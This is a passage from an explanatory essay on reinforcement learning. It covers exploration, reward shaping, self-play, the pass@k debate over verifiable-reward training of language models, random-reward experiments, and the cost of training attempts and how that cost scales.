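To keep the archive manageable, the program groups similar situations, in this case by shrinking the game's image until similar screens look the same. The search produces high-scoring routes, but each works only if nothing unexpected happens. A second phase therefore uses them as demonstrations to train an ordinary policy that can cope with random disturbances.

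The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare and each one takes a long series of correct moves. Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human player. When the archive also recorded the room, position, level and keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. In Pitfall, where earlier methods had never scored any points under the same test conditions, Go-Explore scored 6,954.

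These results came both from better exploration and from being able to save and restore the game. Ecoffet and colleagues developed a version that uses a learned policy to get back to earlier states instead of restoring them. A real robot can't jump back to a saved moment, although it can use a policy trained in a simulator.

### Failing to find and failing to exploit

In the worked example, a policy with $q=0.5$ has about a 62% chance of going right ten times in at least one of 1,000 episodes. It may well find the best solution and still learn to go left, because about 250 rewards of 1 outweigh a single reward of 10. A low final score therefore doesn't show whether the policy never found good behaviour or found it and didn't learn from it.

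Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguishes poor exploration from poor optimization by comparing a policy's average score with the scores of the best 5% of episodes it generated during training. A small gap means that the policy makes good use of what it finds and needs better exploration, while a large gap means that it produced better behaviour during training than it learned to repeat.

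The best episodes were typically two to three times as good as the learned policy. On a set of five Atari games, PPO and another standard method, DQN, closed only about a third of the distance between the starting policy's score and the score of their own best episodes. Even on Montezuma's Revenge, the usual example of an exploration problem, the policy generated many high-scoring episodes, but its average score stayed near zero. HalfCheetah, which standard methods now handle easily, showed almost no gap between the best episodes and the learned policy.

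Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations raised scores but widened the gap, and larger networks also widened it. Berseth concludes that learning from good experience is often the bigger problem. Go-Explore fits this view because it saves a rare success in an archive and trains on it repeatedly.

The gap probably overstates the problem. The best 5% of any varied set of episodes will be above average, if only by luck. Berseth addressed this by using games without randomness, where replaying the best sequence of actions gives the same score, and the policy still scored lower. But in a simplified version of the game Breakout, switching off DQN's random exploratory moves brought its score close to that of its best episodes, so some of the gap came from those moves and not from a failure to learn. Each experiment also had only four runs. The comparison is most useful as a quick diagnosis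 for a particular task.

### The dilemma of sparse and shaped rewards

Removing the reward of 1 from the worked example removes the trap, because the expected reward becomes $10q^{10}$, which keeps rising as $q$ goes from 0 to 1. But then 1,023 of every 1,024 random episodes earn no reward. If success required 20 rights, it would take about a million random episodes to succeed once, and with 30, about a billion. In an example problem, *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives the same kind of growth, $2^N$, for a learner that does nothing to explore. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a simulated task in which a robot arm was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO trained on it for a billion frames without receiving a reward.

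The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which also gives credit for partial progress. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot sent to a coffee machine. A reward only for arriving is sparse and gives the robot too little guidance, while a reward for getting closer may lead it into a dead end near the machine. Shaping can also reward the wrong behavior altogether.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids part of this problem, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The developer picks a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state $s$ that estimates how promising it is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an additional

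$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. The theorem is that this bonus never changes which policies are best. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the policy did in between. Every policy's expected reward therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also show that, without more knowledge of the task, any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy come out best.

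Klassen's (2016) lecture slides illustrate the theorem with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 at the goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, it does best by going round in circles, because one step forward and one step back together earn 2 − 1 = +1. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per step towards the goal, a step back also loses 3 extra points, so the two steps together earn −2, as they did without a bonus. Researchers had run into the circling problem in a more realistic simulation in 1998, when their bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

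The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how hard that policy is to find. In the worked example, suppose the potential is the number of consecutive rights from the start of the episode, and drops to 0 after a left or when the episode ends. Going right three times earns a total bonus of +3, and then going left earns −3. The bonuses add up to zero in every episode, so the expected reward is still $(1-q)^2+10q^{10}$ and its slope at one half is still −0.8. GRPO uses only an episode's total reward, so it would make exactly the same updates as before.

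The bonus can help methods that learn at every step, such as Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that adding the bonus has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to those estimates at the start. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at future reward, and its benefit depends on how good the guess is. If the estimates start too low, just finding the goal can take exponentially long. Starting with optimistic estimates avoids this when actions have predictable results.

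The ideal potential is the expected future reward under the best policy. Klassen points out that this would make learning easy, but a developer who knew it would already have solved the task. Rough approximations can still help, and Ng, Harada and Russell report large reductions in learning time with potentials based on distance to the goal or on subgoals. In those tasks, a person could estimate roughly how far along the agent was, which is much harder to do for an unfinished proof.

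### Self-play as graded difficulty

In competitive games, a policy can avoid this dilemma through self-play, which means playing against itself or a recent copy. It then wins about half its games, the rate at which the push on the log-odds is largest. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game and gets no useful signal, and a strong player gets almost none from beating a beginner. In self-play the opponent improves along with the policy, so the difficulty rises without anyone designing a series of exercises. The reward can depend only on who wins, which avoids rewards for partial progress that could mislead the policy.

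But good opponents don't guarantee steady progress. Lehman and Stanley, reviewing earlier work, list several ways that evolving competitors together can stall. Both sides may settle at a mediocre level or cycle through strategies that beat one another, or one side may get so far ahead that neither learns anything more. Policies can also become too specialised to their usual opponent. Irpan describes pairs of agents that learned to play laser tag against each other but did badly against opponents from another training run that differed only in its random starting conditions.

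Self-play also requires a task with an opponent. A mathematics problem doesn't get harder as the model improves, so developers have to adjust the difficulty themselves, for example by choosing problems the model currently solves about half the time.

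## How much of the success comes from the starting model?

A policy learns nothing about a problem from a right-or-wrong reward until one of its rollouts succeeds. If the pass rate is $p$, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success is $1-(1-p)^8$.

| Pass rate | Chance of a success in 8 rollouts | Average number of rollouts to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 10 |
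| 0.01 | 7.7% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1,000 |

An untrained network falls far below the bottom row. If it picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of writing one particular ten-token answer is 1 in $10^{50}$. A pretrained language model writes mostly sensible text, and some of its answers are right before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gets about 10% of its attempts right on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-style problems. It therefore has successes to learn from straight away, even with a sparse reward that an untrained network would never earn in practice.

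Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) call pretraining a double-edged sword in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. It makes success common enough to learn from, but it also keeps nearly every rollout close to what the model already tends to write. Training can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces, a restriction often called the support limit. Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters in practice, and about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new.

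### More reliable, or more capable?

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is single-attempt accuracy. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved even if 255 attempts fail, so it indicates which problems the model can solve at all.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a starting model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the starting model almost always solves both problems. The trained model still solves the first but has only a 23% chance of solving the second, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

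Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
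| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same pattern appeared across several model families in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained model led at small $k$, but the starting model overtook it, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, another mathematics set, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led the trained model by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

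The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models couldn't. On AIME 2024, one starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but somewhat narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, raised the whole curve, including at large $k$.

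### Two replies

Right answers can come from bad reasoning, and this matters more as the number of attempts, $k$, grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its starting model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and another set of competition problems, which the starting model could already solve within a few attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

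The result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Wen and colleagues had it check each piece of reasoning several times and inspected some of the hardest cases themselves, but it might still favour a trained model's more orderly style. Lucky guesses also can't explain everything Yue and colleagues saw. They read the starting model's reasoning for six AIME problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution to five of them. The curves crossed in programming too, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. But Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on a newer set of coding problems.

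Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, trained models only on single steps, then tested them on problems that combine several. They invented four systems of symbols so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. In one, based on the rotors of an Enigma machine, each letter stands for a number (A is 0, B is 1 and so on), and combining two states means adding them letter by letter, so B,C,A and C,A,B give D,C,B. Each training problem had one such operation, and the test problems had two to five.

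If the steps succeed independently, the chance of completing the whole problem is the product of their success rates. At 30% per step, a five-step problem has a pass rate of $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. Raising each step to 70% gives $0.7^5$, or about 17%, a 69-fold increase. In the experiment, 22.6% of the problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts reached a pass rate of at least 12.5% after training, and these averaged about 60%. The product of the single-step success rates also predicted success on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

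During training, the Llama and Gemma models also lost some single-step skills they had mastered, because GRPO raises the average reward and doesn't protect each skill separately. The Qwen models lost much less.

### What counts as new?

Some of this dispute is about facts. Ordinary RLVR runs often raise pass@1 a great deal without raising pass@256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for five other combinations of model and training data, where ordinary RLVR changed average pass@256 by −0.5 points. But training on easier pieces can turn a problem with no successes in 128 attempts into one that the model usually solves.

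Whether that ability is new depends on the definition. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so hardly anything counts as new if "new" means previously impossible. Wang and colleagues count an ability as absent if 128 attempts all fail. But a model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, so their test can't distinguish impossible from rare. If "new" means a basic skill that the starting model completely lacked, their results don't show one, because training made existing steps more reliable.

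For someone who will run the model once, the definition hardly matters, since a rise from 0.24% to 17% turns a useless system into a sometimes useful one. It matters more for predicting how far training can go. If reliable short solutions make longer ones possible, and those can be reinforced in turn, the starting model's pass@256 is not a fixed limit. The Omni-MATH run, at 450 steps against R1-Zero's 10,400, was too short to show where a long run would end.

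### When does a right answer reinforce a right step?

For this process to work, rewarding final answers has to make the correct intermediate steps more common. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give an exact condition for it in a simplified model of RLVR. The policy already has a fixed set of skills and chooses one at each step, and training uses only the rollouts that the checker accepts. The condition uses what they call the task-advantage ratio:

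$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{answer accepted}\mid\text{the policy uses this skill here})}{P(\text{answer accepted}\mid\text{it uses another skill here})}$$

The expected push on the skill is proportional to $1-1/\rho$. If 30% of rollouts that use the skill succeed and 10% of the others do, then $\rho=3$ and training reinforces the skill. If the percentages are reversed, training suppresses it, even if it belongs to the correct method.

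The ratio depends on the rest of the policy as well as on the problem, because a correct step helps only if the policy can make use of it later. Barzilai and colleagues show this with a very small example. The prompt is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker always accepts "1, 1", and accepts "2, 2" only when the prompt is 1. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability $q$ each time. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds when the second is also 1, which has probability $q$. If its first digit is 2, it needs another 2 and the right prompt, which has probability $(1-q)/2$. So

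$$\rho=\frac{2q}{1-q}$$

which is greater than 1 only if $q$ is above one third. A model that starts at 0.4 learns to write "1, 1" and always succeeds. One that starts at 0.3 learns to write "2, 2" and stays at a pass rate of one half, which is another deceptive local optimum.

When every correct step has a clear advantage, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. Correct steps have this advantage if a wrong step lowers the chance of success without eliminating it, for example because the model sometimes notices and fixes its mistakes. Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for whole chains of reasoning. They show that GRPO makes sound reasoning more common as long as it is more likely than unsound reasoning to lead to right answers.

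The hard case is parity. The input is a row of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the model must multiply the numbers in certain positions without being told which positions. Any wrong choice of positions still gives the right answer half the time, so getting one position right helps only if the model gets all the others right too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the advantage of a correct step ($\rho-1$) is $1/2^{d-1}$ with $d$ numbers. With 20 numbers that is about 1 in 524,000, too small to detect through ordinary sampling noise. Barzilai and colleagues think real reasoning problems are rarely like this, because a mistake usually reduces the chance of a right answer. Nobody has measured the ratio $\rho$ well enough in large language models to say how often the condition holds.

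### Training at the edge of competence

The multiplication of success rates also helps to explain which problems are worth training on. If steps are independent, the pass rate depends on their reliability and number like this:

| Success rate of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% | under 1 in a million |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |
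| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |

A model in the first row can learn from five-step problems but almost never solves 20-step ones. As practice on short problems makes each step more reliable, ten-step problems start to give a useful signal, then 20-step ones. The most useful problems at any moment are those the model solves sometimes but not reliably.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which RLVR improved reasoning most on problems just beyond what the model could already do. Easier and harder problems led to early plateaus. This goes a little further than the earlier result about pass rates near one half, because it concerns the model's later performance on other problems as well as the strength of the update.

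Huang and colleagues studied why training also works when problems of mixed difficulty come in no planned order. They analysed a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can already perform each step but has to learn their order. When it trains only on long problems, small changes to its weights barely affect its reward at first, and this effect shrinks exponentially with problem length. When it trains on a mixture of lengths, it learns the short problems first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable.

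How steadily the model improves depends on the spacing between difficulty levels. If the problems at each level are only a few times longer than those at the last, the easier ones still provide a strong signal when the next level becomes learnable. If the gap is large, that signal fades before the next level becomes learnable, and the reward stays flat for a long time before jumping. Huang and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. Training on a full range of lengths gave steady progress, while training on a few widely spaced lengths gave long plateaus, some of which never ended. A flat reward curve may therefore mean that the training set lacks problems of intermediate difficulty, in which case adding more hard problems would help little.

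### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

If much of the success comes from the starting model, a poor reward might work almost as well as a good one. Shao and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Even rewards that tended to favour wrong answers could help under some conditions. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

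The result is surprising because rewards assigned by coin toss favour no output over any other, so their effects on the model should cancel out on average. Researchers have offered several explanations.

- **Clipping.** Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, GRPO's limit on how far each step can move the policy, favours habits the model already has, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that under random rewards clipping mainly affects how varied the outputs are and doesn't provide a useful signal.
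- **Memorised test problems.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a test on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved the Qwen model steadily, random rewards gave unstable results, and reversed rewards made its performance collapse.
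- **A more accurate starting model.** Such a model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by accident, so random training does it less harm.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that neither memorisation nor accuracy can be the whole explanation. Random rewards also improved performance on arithmetic problems that the researchers generated themselves. The researchers then trained two versions of an OLMo-2 model, saved at different points in pretraining, on the same outputs with the same random rewards. The later version had seen some more carefully chosen, task-focused text, and it gained more on average whichever version had written the outputs. When the later version had written them, it gained an average of 13.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the earlier version.

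The prompts mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 training runs still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The model can't have learned mathematics from meaningless questions, so the training presumably made it better at using what it had already learned.

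Many of these large numbers come from the best of several runs. When the later version trained on the earlier version's outputs, its best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Random rewards seem to push a model in an arbitrary direction that occasionally improves its performance. They are a poor training method, and the experiments are more useful as a warning about interpreting other results.

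A 20-point gain on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is not enough to show that a new reward works, whether the reward comes from a learned judge or any other source, because random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points. A convincing test would compare the new reward with a random one over several runs, use more than one family of models, and include problems written after the models' training data was collected. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, but the 7.7-point advantage over random rewards is better evidence that they work than the full gain. The results on freshly generated arithmetic problems are better evidence still.

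A model's accuracy before training is also a poor guide to how much it will gain from correct rewards. Mao and colleagues found two saved versions of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% on their arithmetic problems. With the same training on correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

### Getting a first success

When a problem is too hard for the model to solve in any practical number of rollouts, the developer has to add information beyond the reward. The simplest way is to give the model a hint, such as the opening of a correct solution, so that it has less left to do. On a ten-step problem with a 70% success rate per step, supplying the first five steps raises the pass rate from 2.8% to 17%. Huang and colleagues mention two recent methods of this kind, POPE and PrefixRL.

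Worked examples of other problems can also help. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026), half of the training prompts include two solved examples at first, and this share falls steadily to zero so that the model can't come to depend on them. One test used Q, a programming language for financial databases that appears in little public code. Ordinary GRPO raised the success rate from 0% to 5.0%, and adding examples raised it to 26.3%. After ordinary GRPO, the model wrote valid Q code 89.1% of the time but seldom solved the problem. On sorting words alphabetically, a small Qwen model succeeded 53.3% of the time after ordinary GRPO and 75.7% when examples were added during training. Showing it examples without training gave 8.7%. The method isn't reliable on every task. With RLOO in place of GRPO, it lowered success at rearranging grids of numbers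 from 8.7% to 1.7%.

To find a model's limits, Cai and colleagues let it attempt each problem 256 times, then pick ten problems it solves only after many attempts and ten it never solves. They have a stronger model write solutions to these 20, train the first model directly on those solutions, and then train it with GRPO on a suitable range of problems. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the starting models and 10.3 above plain RLVR. So it takes few examples to extend the range of problems a model can solve, although some of the gain is due to the stronger model that wrote the solutions.

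A developer can also reuse an earlier training run. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a model already trained with RLVR to help train a new copy of the same starting model. In one of every 16 rollouts, the trained model replaces tokens that the copy chose confidently but to which the trained model assigns low probability. Training uses the edited rollout only if its final answer is right, and the replacements stop after 60 steps. On AIME 2024, this method reached higher accuracy in fewer training steps than DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards uninformative groups. The step count excludes the run that produced the trained model, so the method saves computing power only for a developer who already has such a model.

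## Why does it matter that attempts are cheap?

Even a model that sometimes succeeds needs many attempts to learn from, because each right-or-wrong result carries very little information. So how much an attempt costs largely determines which tasks a developer can afford to train on.

### The price of a bit

Information theory measures a result by how much uncertainty it removes. The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. If a policy's pass rate is $p$, the average number of bits in one right-or-wrong result is

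$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H(p)$ is 1 when $p$ is one half. It falls towards 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, because the result becomes almost certain in advance. Dividing the cost of an attempt by $H(p)$ gives the cost per bit.

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Dollars per bit, one-cent attempts | Dollars per bit, ten-dollar attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.02 | 21 |
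| 1% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 124 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.88 | 877 |

Suppose a developer has $10,000 to spend on a task with a pass rate of 0.1%. If each attempt costs one cent, the developer can run a million attempts and expect about 1,000 successes. If each costs ten dollars, the developer can run only 1,000 attempts and expect one success, with a 37% chance of getting none. Raising the pass rate to 1% first, for example with hints, would make each bit of information from the pass/fail results cost about a seventh as much.

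The cost of an attempt includes the cost of checking it. If a policy designs a molecule for a cent and a laboratory charges ten dollars to test it, the attempt costs $10.01, and a faster policy would save at most a cent. An hour spent running a test suite also counts, as does the time a person spends comparing outputs.

The information also arrives unevenly. At a pass rate of 1%, a failure provides about 0.01 bits and a success about 6.6. As *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes, the model usually gets no training signal, and when it does get one, the update is outsized. Averaging out these large updates takes even more attempts.

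### Games, simulators and 12,800 networks

Reinforcement learning had its early successes where attempts took almost no resources. Irpan reports that Rainbow, the most efficient Atari method of 2017, needed about 18 million frames per game, or 83 hours of play, to match human performance on the median game. Most people learn these games in minutes. The previous best method had needed 70 million frames, and the original DQN still fell short after 200 million.

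AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training. At half an hour a game, one person would need about 2,500 years of nonstop play to complete that many.

Neural architecture search worked with only 12,800 attempts, each of which took a lot of compute, partly because its reward was graded. The reward was the trained network's accuracy, which can carry up to 6.7 bits of information when rounded to the nearest percentage point. Irpan adds that design choices probably affect accuracy more or less independently, which makes it easier to tell which ones helped. The reward also measured what the researchers wanted to improve.

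Failed runs add to the number of training steps a developer needs. When Irpan trained a policy to balance a simulated pendulum, three of ten runs failed, although all ten differed only in their random starting conditions. A developer who tests ten settings, with five runs per setting and a million steps per run, will use 50 million steps.

### Ord's argument about information

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar accounting to language models in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model predicts each token of an existing text and then sees the right one. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can't learn more than that from one token. Most text is fairly predictable to a partly trained model, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of training.

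In reinforcement learning, the model has to write a whole attempt to get at most 1 bit of information. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a hundred times less if it takes a million tokens, as Ord guesses for software tasks that take a person an hour or two. Ord concludes that an hour of reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining.

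By this measure, the 5.3 million right-or-wrong results in R1-Zero's training run carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. Even so, the run made the model about five times as accurate on AIME 2024.

One reason is that the bits are relevant. Ord raises this point against his own argument, noting that whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while much of the information in web text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little use. A model's attempts also contain its own mistakes, which are mostly absent from web text. The figures are upper limits, so they don't measure how much a model learns from either kind of training.

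Mao and colleagues make a similar point about choosing the best of several training runs. They prove that if the runs used no information about which answers are right, choosing one of $N$ runs can add at most $\log_2 N$ bits of that information. Picking one of eight runs therefore adds at most 3 bits, although those bits can correspond to a large difference in score.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth, and that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what it teaches. The evidence for this is mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

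### What more computing power buys

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares two charts OpenAI published of its o1 model's accuracy on AIME. In one, letting the model use 100 times as much computing power to answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training.

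Early gains were still cheap because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the training budget. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, spending ten times as much on it raises the total by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point in October 2025, and predicted perhaps one more jump before cheap scaling ended.

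Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that better algorithms can make them much steeper. It agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that these outputs cost money every time the model is used. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year.

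Low information per token doesn't by itself explain why performance rises slowly with computing power in reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing power as pretraining, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply on a logarithmic scale. The slope flattens only if each bit of information takes more computing power to obtain as training goes on, which could happen as attempts get longer.

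The best public measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on them. They fitted the pass rate on unseen mathematics problems to an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used so far, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the computing power at which the run has made half its total gain. $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B=2$, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, a run has made 80% of its gain at twice $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$.

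Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and the second half followed it closely. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer outputs slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a short trial can favour the wrong method. A larger model surpassed the smaller model's final result using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute.

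These forecasts are less reliable outside the training domain. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. Mathematics scores followed the forecasts, but coding and planning scores often didn't. In two runs, an S-curve and a straight line fitted the early data about equally well, but one run then followed the line while the other levelled off. So early results may not show how close a run is to its ceiling.

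Reinforcement learning has produced large gains at the leading companies. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Loss therefore misses these gains. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either and scored 137. Part of o1's lead comes from its longer reasoning when it answers.

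Progress has also continued since Ord's forecast, most visibly in mathematics, so a general stall looks unlikely. That progress doesn't settle his point about how much computing power is needed, because companies rarely publish how much went into each gain.

A narrow skill can need far less data. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on sets of only 100 to 500 problems about counting, graphs and positions on a grid. A program generated the answers as well as the problems, such as counting the numbers from 1 to 100 that are both even and divisible by 3 (the answer is 16). Training on easy problems also helped with harder ones, but a mixture of difficulties was up to five times as sample-efficient. The easy and mixed sets differed in several ways, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Training still takes more attempts than there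 are problems, because with GRPO the model tries each problem several times.

### Long tasks, laboratories and robots

An AI agent that works on a large piece of software may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before anyone can test the result. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 500,000 tokens at 15 dollars per million, or 7.50 dollars per attempt, compared with about 4 cents for R1-Zero. At that price, 64 attempts at one task cost 480 dollars per training run, or 2,400 dollars if the developer uses the task in five runs. Mechanize builds such tasks, so it has an interest in showing that good ones are worth paying for. But a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought even a lower estimate of 10 to 1,000 dollars per task was 10 to 100 times too low.

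The agent also needs somewhere to practise. According to the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis, replicas of websites for this purpose often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Reuse makes them affordable, since a $20,000 replica used for a million attempts adds only two cents to the cost of each attempt. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on training environments in a year.

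Time can be a harder limit than money. R1-Zero's training made an update about once a minute. If each attempt took a month, 100 updates would take more than eight years. Running thousands of attempts in parallel would make each update more accurate but wouldn't make the next one come sooner. Developers can avoid idle time by starting new attempts while the policy is updating. Khatri and colleagues found that this reached about the same performance ceiling with less computing power.

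Training attempts may not need to be as long as the final task. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving when given more computing power per task than they ever had in training. If that holds for month-long projects, training on shorter ones could be enough.

Laboratory experiments and robot trials are also hard to repeat quickly. A cell culture takes days to grow no matter how much computing power is available, and when a robot drops a cup, somebody has to clear up before it can try again. Irpan noted in 2018 that Boston Dynamics, known for its agile robots, mostly used classical control methods instead of reinforcement learning.

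Simulation avoids much of this time and expense. In one project that Irpan describes, simulated bodies learned to run and jump using 64 parallel workers for over 100 hours, which would have taken one worker about nine months. But a simulator has to be accurate about whatever the policy learns to rely on, and there may be no such simulator for a new chemical reaction.

Software can also be reset to a saved point. Suppose an agent's work goes well for the first 400,000 tokens of a 500,000-token task. Eight attempts from the beginning take 4 million tokens, while sharing the first 400,000 tokens and running eight different endings takes 1.2 million. But comparing those endings teaches the policy only about that last part of the task.

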